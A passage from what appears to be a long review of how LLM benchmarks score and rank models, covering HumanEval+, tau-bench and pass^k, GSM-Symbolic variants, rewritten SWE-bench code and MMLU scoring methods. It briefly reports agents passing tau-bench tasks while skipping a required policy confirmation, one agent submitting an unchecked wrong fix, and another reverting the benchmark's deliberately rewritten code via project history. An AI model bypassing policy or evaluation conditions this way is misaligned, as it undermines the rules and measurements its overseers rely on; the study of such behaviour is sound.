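| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 | 4.2 | 7 |

On the original tests, ChatGPT solved as many problems as WizardCoder and three more than Phind. On HumanEval+, it solved two fewer than WizardCoder and six fewer than Phind. Its score fell 5.6 points more than Phind's, after starting 1.9 points higher. The questions and the models' programs were the same on both tests, and only the checking was stricter on HumanEval+, so neither memorised answers nor a different prompt format can explain the change in ranking.

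However, the ranking stayed mostly the same, even though scores fell by up to 23% of their original value. Among the 26 models compared, 320 pairs have no tie on either version. Of these, 315 keep their order and five reverse, so Kendall's tau is about 0.97 if tied pairs are left out.

The swaps near the top also depend on greedy decoding. When Liu and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and averaged the results, Phind already led ChatGPT on the original tests, by 71.6% to 69.4%, and WizardCoder trailed ChatGPT on both the original tests and HumanEval+. Phind's six-problem lead on HumanEval+ is 3.7 points, while the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points if the models' errors are unrelated and 3.7 points if their results correlate at 0.5. The stricter tests did change the ranking for these particular programs, but that is too little evidence to conclude that Phind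 was better at programming.

The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the 764 tests to a small set that would catch the same mistakes. When they kept just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solutions, an average of 11.3 per problem, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. A test can run every line of a program without triggering the mistake in it. They also tried choosing tests that other models' wrong programs had failed. With an average of 13.8 of these per problem, GPT-4 scored 78.7%, close to its score on the full set.

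EvalPlus is still in use. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) uses it to test models including GPT-5 on HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. EvalPlus raises the average number of tests per MBPP problem from 3 to 105.

### Checking what an agent leaves behind

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by checking the company's database after each conversation, because a conversation can go many ways and still end well. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing its records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The researchers wrote these instructions so that the policy and the customer's wishes together allow only one correct final database.

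In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants the one that saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should process the return. The verifier then checks two things:

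- The database must be identical to the one that results from returning the bottle and refunding her credit card.
- The agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

Each check gives 1 or 0, and the task score is their product. The agent can look up any number of records and word its messages in any way, since neither affects the database.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends tau-bench for studying reliability partly because comparing databases leaves no room for subjective judgement. However, Yao and colleagues note that an agent still passes if it breaks the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm. When they removed the policy from the agent's prompt, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but by only 4.4 on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. Success on a shop task is therefore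 weak evidence that the agent consulted the rules.

### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The similar-looking pass@k, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* uses for HumanEval, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

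Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The second subtracts the share of groups in which every attempt failed. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, the two measures quickly diverge:

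| *k* | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

Pass@k may matter most to a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer who gets only one attempt doesn't benefit if a later attempt would have succeeded.

GPT-4o completed 61.2% of tau-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt in 2024, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was below 25%. If it had had the same 61.2% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded on 61.2% of the tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would also have been 61.2%. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-4o was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others. The all-snapshots rule in MATH() also rewards consistency, but across versions of a question with different values, while tau-bench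 repeats the same task and only the conversation varies.

Other benchmarks have since adopted repeated attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times and requires the final database to match the expected one exactly, with no unwanted changes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which also judges agents by the final state, found that success on a single attempt overestimates reliability by 20–40%.

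### Tau-bench in 2026

Strong models now complete most of the older tau-bench tasks. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models on the English version while building a Japanese one. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2 shared the top score of 87.3% on the airline tasks. Qwen3.5-397B led with 88.9% on the shop tasks and 98.5% on a newer set about mobile-phone support. GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks in 2024, but developers have since revised the tasks.

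These figures include a correction to the scoring. When an agent produced an empty response or a malformed tool call, tau-bench's software treated it as a technical fault, retried the attempt up to three times, and left the attempt out of the average if the problem persisted. Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures. The table shows how this changed the airline scores of five of the models.

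| Model | Faulty attempts left out | Faulty attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the 11 models, dropped from first place to last. Half of its 150 airline attempts had ended in an empty response. The database check was the same in both columns, so its drop came entirely from the rule about which attempts to include. The other changes are small, and some may be due to chance. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol gained two points, which counting more failures can't explain. The leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks.

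A newer set of 97 banking tasks is much harder. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) make the agent search 698 documents for the bank's rules and the names of some of the tools it needs. GPT-5.2 had the best single-attempt result in March 2026, at 25.5%, and no model scored above 13.4% when it had to succeed on all four attempts. Searching is only part of the difficulty, because even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 39.7% on one attempt and 26.8% on all four.

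Some models' scores also drop more than others' when they have to repeat a success. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was competitive on single attempts but dropped more sharply than GPT-5.2 as *k* increased. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, also says in its announcement of the expanded version, *𝜏³-Bench*, that some models with lower overall scores are much more consistent. A ranking of agents can therefore depend on *k*.

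### Requirements that multiply

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options will get about 25% of the questions right. HumanEval requires a complete function and tau-bench requires a correct series of actions, and a model is very unlikely to produce either by guessing. Some IFEval instructions, such as a generous word limit, are easier to satisfy by accident. Small mistakes can also cause an otherwise good output to fail. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of GPT-4o's failures on the shop tasks. In 55% of them, the agent had entered a wrong detail in a tool call or given the customer wrong or incomplete information, though it had typically chosen the right kind of action.

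A task may also have several requirements, all of which the model must meet. In one banking task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents failed because they carried out the requests in the order the customer made them. In the shop tasks, the agent had only partly completed the request in 19% of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined, and success became less likely as tasks required more database changes.

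If a model meets or fails each requirement independently, its probability of meeting all of them is the product of the individual probabilities. The table compares two invented models on a task with three independent requirements.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Meets any one requirement | 95% | 90% |
| Meets all three | 86% | 73% |
| Meets all three in four attempts out of four | 54% | 28% |

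P is ahead of Q in every row, and its lead grows from 5 points to 26. Strict verifiers can therefore produce low scores and wide gaps without changing the ranking.

Two models can rank differently on instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, even when both are computed from the same responses, if their mistakes are distributed differently. Suppose two models answer 100 prompts with three instructions each. Model R breaks 30 instructions, all in the same ten prompts, so its accuracy is 90% at both levels. Model S breaks only 24, but each is in a different prompt, so it leads R by 92% to 90% at the instruction level and trails by 76% to 90% at the prompt level.

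## What varied questions do to scores and rankings

GSM-Symbolic changes the questions of GSM8K but keeps its scoring method, so it can isolate the effect of changing the questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues used it in 2024 to test 25 models, from Google's small Gemma-2b to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each model answered 100 original questions and 50 variants of each. The prompts included eight solved examples and a request for step-by-step working. On average, models scored about 5 points lower on the variants, but their ranking hardly changed.

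Newer models have replaced all of these, but researchers are still arguing about what the drop means.

### Names, numbers and extra clauses

Changing only the names of people, places, foods and currencies had a small effect. The models' scores on the original questions were close to the middle of the range of their scores on the renamed versions. Changing only the numbers lowered the average score more and made scores vary more between sets of variants. For almost all models, the effect was largest when both names and numbers changed.

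This pattern fits two explanations. Models may remember the original answers, which stay correct when the names change but not when the numbers do. They may also make mistakes in the new arithmetic that different numbers require.

Mirzadeh and colleagues then made the questions easier or harder by removing or adding clauses. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call.

| Version | What changes | Correct answer |
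|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | Every minute costs $0.60 | $36 |
| GSM-Symbolic | After 10 minutes, the price drops to $0.50 a minute | $31 |
| One clause more | After 25 minutes, it drops again to $0.30 | $24 |
| Two clauses more | Bills above $10 get a 25% discount | $18 |

Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

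The table shows the scores of six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
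| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

For most models, each added clause lowered the score more than the one before. Gemma2-9b-it's score fell by 11 points with the first and by another 26 with the second. Because the number of reasoning steps grows only linearly, Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that language models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. They also acknowledge that one clause need not mean one step. In the phone example, the second added clause requires checking a condition on a subtotal, which is a different kind of task from applying a third price. o1-preview's score hardly fell, so even in 2024 the steep decline was specific to certain models.

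Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on questions at one level of difficulty didn't improve its score at the next. The 10,000 training questions each had one added clause and came from templates that weren't in the test. The model's score rose slightly on test questions with one added clause and fell on those with two.

The irrelevant clause lowered every model's score compared with the original questions, by 67 points for Phi-3-mini and 19 for o1-preview. In one experiment, the prompt included eight solved variants of the same question, all without the irrelevant clause. Models such as Llama3-8B still scored about as low as before, but some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a lot.

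Some of the irrelevant clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One question gives the prices of 10 loaves and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, the difference between the full purchases. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because the wording suggests that the donation matters. Part of the drop on GSM-NoOp may therefore come from reasonable interpretations of the questions.

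### How far the order changes

Any comparison of rankings has to exclude five rows of the published results, those for Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b, Gemma2-2b, Gemma2-9b and Llama3-8b. These are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Each is listed with exactly the same average on the variants as its instruction-tuned version and the same standard deviation to two decimal places, which would almost never happen with two different models.

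The repeated values seem to belong to the instruction-tuned models. When Długosz and colleagues reran these models, the published figure was closer to the instruction-tuned version's new score in all five cases. Because of the error, Gemma-7b appears to lose 24.4 points on the variants and Llama3-8b appears to gain 13.6, two of the most striking results in the table. In the rerun, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points and Llama3-8b lost 7.6.

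Without these rows, 20 models remain. They form 190 pairs, two of which are tied on the original questions. The table compares the order on the originals with the order on each version, leaving out the two ties.

| Version | Average score of the 20 models | Pairs that reverse, out of 188 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 69.8 | – | – |
| One clause fewer | 72.0 | 10 | 0.89 |
| New names and numbers | 64.8 | 5 | 0.95 |
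| One clause more | 51.1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Two clauses more | 37.0 | 3 | 0.97 |
| Irrelevant clause | 27.2 | 11 | 0.88 |

The drop in average score doesn't reliably predict how much the ranking changes. Adding two clauses lowered the average by almost 33 points but reversed the order of only three pairs of models, while the easiest version raised the average by 2 points and reversed ten pairs. Harder questions often widened the gaps between strong models. For example, GPT-4o-mini was 1 point behind o1-preview on the original questions and 21.6 points behind on those with two added clauses.

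New names and numbers alone reversed these five pairs:

| Ahead on the originals | Ahead on the variants | Scores on the originals | Scores on the variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 96 and 95 | 92.7 and 94.9 |
| o1-preview | o1-mini | 96 and 93 | 92.7 and 94.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | 95 and 93 | 91.7 and 94.5 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | Phi-3-mini | 87 and 85 | 79.1 and 80.7 |
| Mathstral-7b | Llama3-8b-instruct | 80 and 74 | 74.0 and 74.6 |

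Chance could explain all five leads on the original questions. The largest is Mathstral's 6 points. With 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is 5.9 points if the two models' errors are unrelated, and about 4.2 if their results correlate at 0.5. The largest lead on the variants is o1-mini's 2.8 points over GPT-4o-mini, which chance could also explain if the 5,000 variants give only as much information as about 243 independent questions.

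The full GSM8K test set supports this reading. On all 1,319 questions, the four OpenAI models rank in the order GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1-preview, GPT-4o-mini, the same order as on the variants. All three reversals at the top disappear on this larger static test. The leads are tiny there too, at most 0.7 points between neighbouring models, so the exact match is partly luck. The two reversals among the smaller models remain, and two others appear.

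On GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant clause to the questions, nine of the eleven reversals involve models that scored between 11% and 21%, with leads of 5.5 points or less. The clearest change is again between GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. GPT-4o-mini led by an insignificant 2 points on the original questions but trailed by 11.9 points on GSM-NoOp, where the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points. The original questions were too easy to show which of the two models was better at ignoring distractions.

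### Whether the drop exceeds chance

A 5-point drop is hard to establish for a single model because its static score is based on 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that, because of this uncertainty, the drops are not significant under the test proposed in ICLR Blogposts.

In their defence, they argue that the test is based on the wrong idea of reasoning. They compare a model to a pupil who takes an exam with ten grade-school and ten high-school questions. A pupil who has mastered only the grade-school material gets 50% every time, while someone who guesses each answer by flipping a coin gets 50% only on average. Likewise, a model that understands a question should solve it whatever the characters are called, and a model that doesn't should always fail it. Gemma2-9b doesn't meet this standard, because it solves some questions in their original form but fails renamed versions of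 them.

That is good evidence of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the original scores are too high. A model can be inconsistent from version to version and still average the same on the originals and the variants, like the invented Model A in the discussion of MATH().

The full test set offers a partial check on whether the 100 original questions happened to be easy. The 20 models averaged 69.0% on all 1,319 questions and 69.8% on the 100, so the 100 were at most slightly easier than the rest. The average drop is still 4.3 points when measured against the full set.

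The regression of Długosz and colleagues, which gives each template its own baseline, is a mixed model. For one language model at a time, they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*_template

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The term "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The baseline *u* is high for easy templates and low for hard ones. The number of interest is *b*, because *e*<sup>*b*</sup> is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when a variant replaces the original. A ratio of 1 means no change.

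For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the odds ratio was 0.23. If the model would solve a template's original question 80% of the time, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 0.23 gives odds of 0.92, which is a probability of 48%. For an easier original question that the model would solve 99% of the time, the same ratio lowers the probability only to about 96%.

All eight models with a significant change did worse on the variants. But 20 tests at the usual 5% level will produce about one significant result by chance even if nothing has changed. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on.

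| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.432 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.443 |
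| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.588 |

Only Phi-2's result remains statistically significant after the correction. This limits conclusions about individual models, but it doesn't mean that the other 19 were unaffected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points, close to the figure from 2024. Chance errors that were independent across models would very rarely lower so many of the scores.

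The errors are not independent, though, because every model answered the same 100 originals and the same variants. If the originals are slightly easier for reasons unrelated to memory, all the models will do better on them. The fact that all the models scored lower on the variants is therefore strong evidence that the variants are harder for them, but it is only weak evidence about the reason.

The drops of individual models also changed considerably when they were measured again. In 2024, Llama3-8b-instruct seemed unaffected by the variants, scoring 74.0% on the originals and 74.6% on the variants. In the rerun, it fell from 77.0% to 69.9%. Phi-2's drop grew from 11.6 points to 20.3. Długosz and colleagues suggest different model versions and small differences in prompt formatting as causes. Both models' results shifted by more than 7 points between runs, so a drop that is 4 points smaller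 is not reliable evidence that one model is more robust than another.

The order changed a little more in the rerun, with 10 of 190 pairs reversed and a tau of 0.89. Phi-2 was in four of the reversed pairs and fell from ninth place to thirteenth. It led Gemma-7b by 60% to 48% on the originals and trailed it by 39.7% to 47.7% on the variants. Both leads exceed what chance would explain if the two models' results correlate at 0.5, but fall just short if their errors are unrelated. This pair is the best candidate for a real reversal in either set of results, but with 190 pairs to choose from, one could look this strong by chance.

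### The effect of larger numbers

The variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared the distributions of all integers written as digits in the two sets of questions. At the size where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals, far more than chance would explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that the variants have more three-digit answers but judged the overall increase insignificant.

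To see whether this matters, Długosz's team gave every question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its integers. Each extra digit in a number adds roughly 1 to the load. The original question about Sophie's toys contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a load of about 5.1. A variant with 40, 25, 17 and 175 has a load of about 6.5. The measure ignores fractions, decimals and the difficulty of the required operations.

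The team then added the number load to the regression for the eight models in the table above. With the original prompt, four of them made more errors when the load was higher. For Phi-2, each additional unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76. By that estimate, the change in Sophie's numbers would lower an 80% chance of a correct answer to about 74%.

Once the regression accounted for number load, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight models. That can happen for two reasons. Either the numbers explain the drop, or the extra term makes the estimate less precise. The odds ratios help to tell these apart:

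- Phi-3.5-mini's ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers plausibly account for about half of the effect on the log-odds scale.
- Gemma-2b's moved only from 0.42 to 0.49. Most of its drop is still there, and the estimate has simply become too uncertain to pass the test.
- Gemma-2-9b's went from 0.43 to 0.40, so the size of the numbers explains none of its drop.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also measured how often a model miscalculates. Of the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. A typical question from these templates needs about three calculations, according to counts by Enevoldsen and colleagues. If errors are independent and each one ruins the answer, arithmetic errors would lead to wrong answers on 3.4% of the original questions and 5.2% of the variants. The difference would account for about 1.8 of the 7.9 points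 the model lost. This estimate covers only miscalculated equations, not cases in which larger numbers lead a model to set up the wrong calculation.

Another way to isolate the effect of arithmetic is to have code do the calculations. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solved examples as short Python functions, asked the models to answer in the same form, and ran the code. Phi-2's 20-point drop vanished. It solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants with the simpler of two code prompts, and number load no longer predicted its errors. Arithmetic was therefore a large part of the problem for Phi-2, the one model whose drop is beyond doubt.

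The same experiment included two other prompts that kept the solutions in ordinary language but changed their wording or layout. For five of the eight models, including Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B, the drop was not significant with any of the four new prompts. When its solution had to list the given quantities first, Gemma-2-9b scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants. The team found no explanation for the original drops of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral other than patterns learned in training.

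Chance may also explain part of this result. The researchers chose these eight models because their drops were large in the first experiment. Some of those drops were probably large by luck, and a group selected this way will usually show smaller drops when measured again. Simply repeating the old prompt might have had a similar effect to using new ones.

### Newer models and other languages

The multilingual version of the benchmark by Enevoldsen and colleagues uses cleaner templates and covers newer models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. All are open-weight and have at most 72 billion parameters. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the variants than on the originals.

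The correlation between the drop and a model's accuracy was −0.02, so strong models lost about as many points as weak ones. Models of similar ability can still lose different amounts, because a correlation near zero means only that losses don't tend to be larger at either end of the ranking.

The drop depended on the language. It was smallest in English, at 1.7 points (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0), and largest in Russian, at 5.5 points. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested two possible reasons, the amount of web text in a language and its grammatical distance from English. Both predict how well models do in a language, but neither predicted how much their scores drop on variants. Memorised English questions would be expected to make the drop larger in English, where it was smallest. The Russian drop is harder to explain, and may be due as much to the translated templates as to the models.

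In English, therefore, the gap between original and varied grade-school questions is now too small to distinguish from zero for these models as a group. Better templates and better models could each have narrowed it, but the experiment can't separate their effects. For the strongest models, the gap had already closed in 2024. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants.

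### Rewriting the code around a bug

Software offers a harder test of the same idea, because a programmer can change how code looks without changing what it does. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies this to SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In these benchmarks, an agent receives a real project's complete code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Unit tests then check whether the fix works.

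The team wrote 14 transformations that preserve a program's behaviour. Some are changes a developer might make, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement and reversing its condition, or renaming a local variable. Others insert code that has no effect. Two of them copy names or phrases from the problem description into dead code, so that an agent searching for those words finds the wrong place.

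Each variant applied three randomly chosen transformations to 70% of the suitable places in the selected files, which always included the files the agent had to edit. Preserving behaviour is difficult in a large project. For example, swapping *a* + *b* for *b* + *a* is harmless for numbers but changes the result for text, so the program skips any place where it can't establish the type. To check the transformations, the team applied each one throughout three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran the relevant tests on each variant before giving it to an agent.

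The four models in the experiment were Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Each ran with two scaffolds, which are the programs that let a model read files and run commands. Mini-SWE agent offers only a command line, while OpenCode has more than a dozen tools and can delegate work to sub-agents. With two benchmarks, this makes 16 combinations. On each of 54 tasks, every pairing of model and scaffold made 20 attempts with the original code and one attempt on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

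Agents did worse on the rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations, and the drop was significant in six. If rewriting had no effect, fewer than one significant drop would be expected. Unlike the GSM-Symbolic results, these include repeated attempts on the originals too, so the static score is as well measured as the functional one. The trade-off is a small selection of 54 tasks, and the confidence intervals describe only those tasks, not the benchmarks they come from.

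Most of the drops were small. The largest was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The success rate must have fallen by nearly 40 points on average on those three tasks, while it barely changed on the other 23. Opus's score could also fall further than the other models' scores because Mahmud and colleagues had chosen tasks that Opus could solve.

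Rewriting the code didn't change which of the two scaffolds scored higher on either benchmark. Averaged over the four models, mini-SWE agent solved 89.1% of the original SWE-bench Verified tasks and OpenCode solved 81.2%, and the gap stayed at about 8 points on the rewritten code. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode led by 3.0 points on the original code, but its average score dropped by 3.7 points on the rewritten code while mini-SWE agent's dropped by 1.9, which cut the lead to 1.2 points.

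Ranking the models by how little they lose gives a much less stable order. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models with mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) but the most with OpenCode (5.2 points). Opus had the largest drop of all with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro, but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and task, and that no model is robust in general.

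Chance probably contributes to this disorder. For an agent that solves about 85% of 28 tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition, the standard error of the drop can be as high as 2 points. Qwen's two drops differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference can be as high as 3 points. When all the drops are within a few points of each other, their order will change from one experiment to the next even if the models are equally robust.

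Rewriting the code also raised the cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified in all eight combinations, by up to 23%. The success rate doesn't reflect this increase, because an agent that reads twice as much code before finding the bug gets the same credit.

The agents' records show several ways harmless changes led to failure. Opus searched a project for a term from the problem description and was led to the planted decoys. Kimi saw a unit test fail, blamed harmlessly rewritten text in the code, and submitted its incorrect fix without looking further. In one run, MiniMax noticed from the project's history that the latest commit had altered the code, so it restored the original version and made its final changes to that.

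## How the way of answering changes the ranking

A ranking can also change with the way models answer, even when the questions and reference answers stay the same. The harness may compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, have the model write the letter of an option, or hide the options and let the model answer in its own words.

### One question, three procedures

The MMLU question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100 has the options A (75), B (76), C (22) and D (23), and B is correct.

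*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) defines two common forms of likelihood scoring, lettered and cloze. In lettered scoring, the original MMLU method, the prompt lists all the options and the most probable letter counts as the model's answer. In cloze scoring, the harness puts each option after the question separately and compares how probable the texts "75", "76", "22" and "23" are. The options never appear together, so their order can't affect the result.

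A long option would usually lose in cloze scoring, because each additional token (a word or piece of a word) lowers the probability of the whole text. Many harnesses therefore average the log-probability over the option's *T* tokens:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + ... + log *p*_T) / *T*

Averaging log probabilities over an option's tokens can change which option scores highest. An option with two tokens of probability 0.5 and 0.2 has a total probability of 0.10, which is lower than a one-token option at 0.25. But the longer option's average log probability is −1.15, which is higher than the one-token option's −1.39.

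In the second procedure, the model writes text and a program searches that text for an answer letter. In the third, the model gets no options, and a program, a person or another model compares its answer with the reference. The table shows how a hypothetical model could do on the MMLU question.

| Procedure | Options shown | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze likelihood | No | "75" is slightly more probable than "76" | Wrong |
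| Lettered likelihood | Yes | B is the most probable letter | Right |
| Written letter, at most eight tokens | Yes | "To count the numbers in the list" | Wrong, no letter found |
| Free answer | No | "100 − 25 + 1 = 76" | Right |

This model can solve the problem if it has room to write out the calculation. A model can also do better with multiple choice. If it arrives at 77, it gets the free answer wrong, but when 77 is not among the options, it may try again and choose 76.

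With greedy decoding, lettered likelihood and written letters give the same answer whenever a letter is the most probable first token, because the model writes that letter. They can differ when the model would start with anything else, such as "The" or a line of reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-14B scored 75.8% on MMLU when the harness compared the options' likelihoods after a plain prompt with five solved examples. It scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the harness compared the letters' probabilities at the start of a chat reply. This is probably because the model's chat replies don't normally start with a letter, so the probabilities at that position are a poor guide to the answer it would give.

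*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives three reasons for using likelihood scoring: there is no answer letter to extract, the result doesn't depend on random sampling, and the order of the options matters less. The first two advantages are real, but the third is certain only for cloze scoring. Cloze scoring also has a weakness of its own, because the most probable text may not be the answer the model would give. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned questions and their options into statements and ranked the statements by likelihood. Across 95 models and 10 benchmarks, the results differed systematically from the models' answers to the same questions, and the team concluded that the two methods are not interchangeable.

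### Letters, option texts and positions

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how much such choices affect a leaderboard. The paper tested 11 models on MMLU using different scoring methods, including a third form of likelihood scoring called hybrid. Hybrid scoring shows the model all the options, as lettered scoring does, but compares the probabilities of the option texts instead of the letters.

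| Scoring | Options shown | What is compared | Average score | Range | Pairs reversed, out of 55 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered | Yes | Letters | 56.5 | 41.8–73.4 | – | – |
| Hybrid | Yes | Option texts | 44.2 | 37.7–59.5 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Cloze | No | Option texts | 44.2 | 40.4–49.3 | 13 | 0.53 |

Lettered and hybrid scoring use the same prompt, so the eight reversals between them come entirely from how the harness scores the answer. Cloze scoring also leaves the options out of the prompt, which didn't lower the average any further but did narrow the gaps between the models' scores. Yi-34b led Llama2-7b by 31.6 points with lettered scoring and by 8.5 with cloze scoring, and small leads reverse more easily. Yi-6b fell from third place to eighth.

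The position of the correct answer had an even larger effect. Llama2-7b came last in the ordinary test with 41.8%. When Alzahrani and colleagues moved every correct answer to position A, it scored 66.4% and came first. When they moved every correct answer to D, it scored 23.4%. The model's score changed this much because it strongly preferred A.

Small changes in the prompt's wording hardly affected the ranking. Removing the subject's name reversed the order of only one pair of models, which had been 0.01 points apart. Ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" reversed two pairs.

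### Twelve models under 26 settings

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran a larger test on 12 newer open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered the same 3,679 four-option questions from MMLU, ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

Each model answered every question under 26 settings. Twenty-four of these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options. In them, the model wrote up to eight tokens, and a program searched the output for a letter or digit. The other two settings used cloze likelihood with slightly different prompts. In the reference setting, the model wrote a letter and the options were in their original order.

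Four models came first under at least one setting, and eight reached the top three. The table shows the four winners, with scores in percent.

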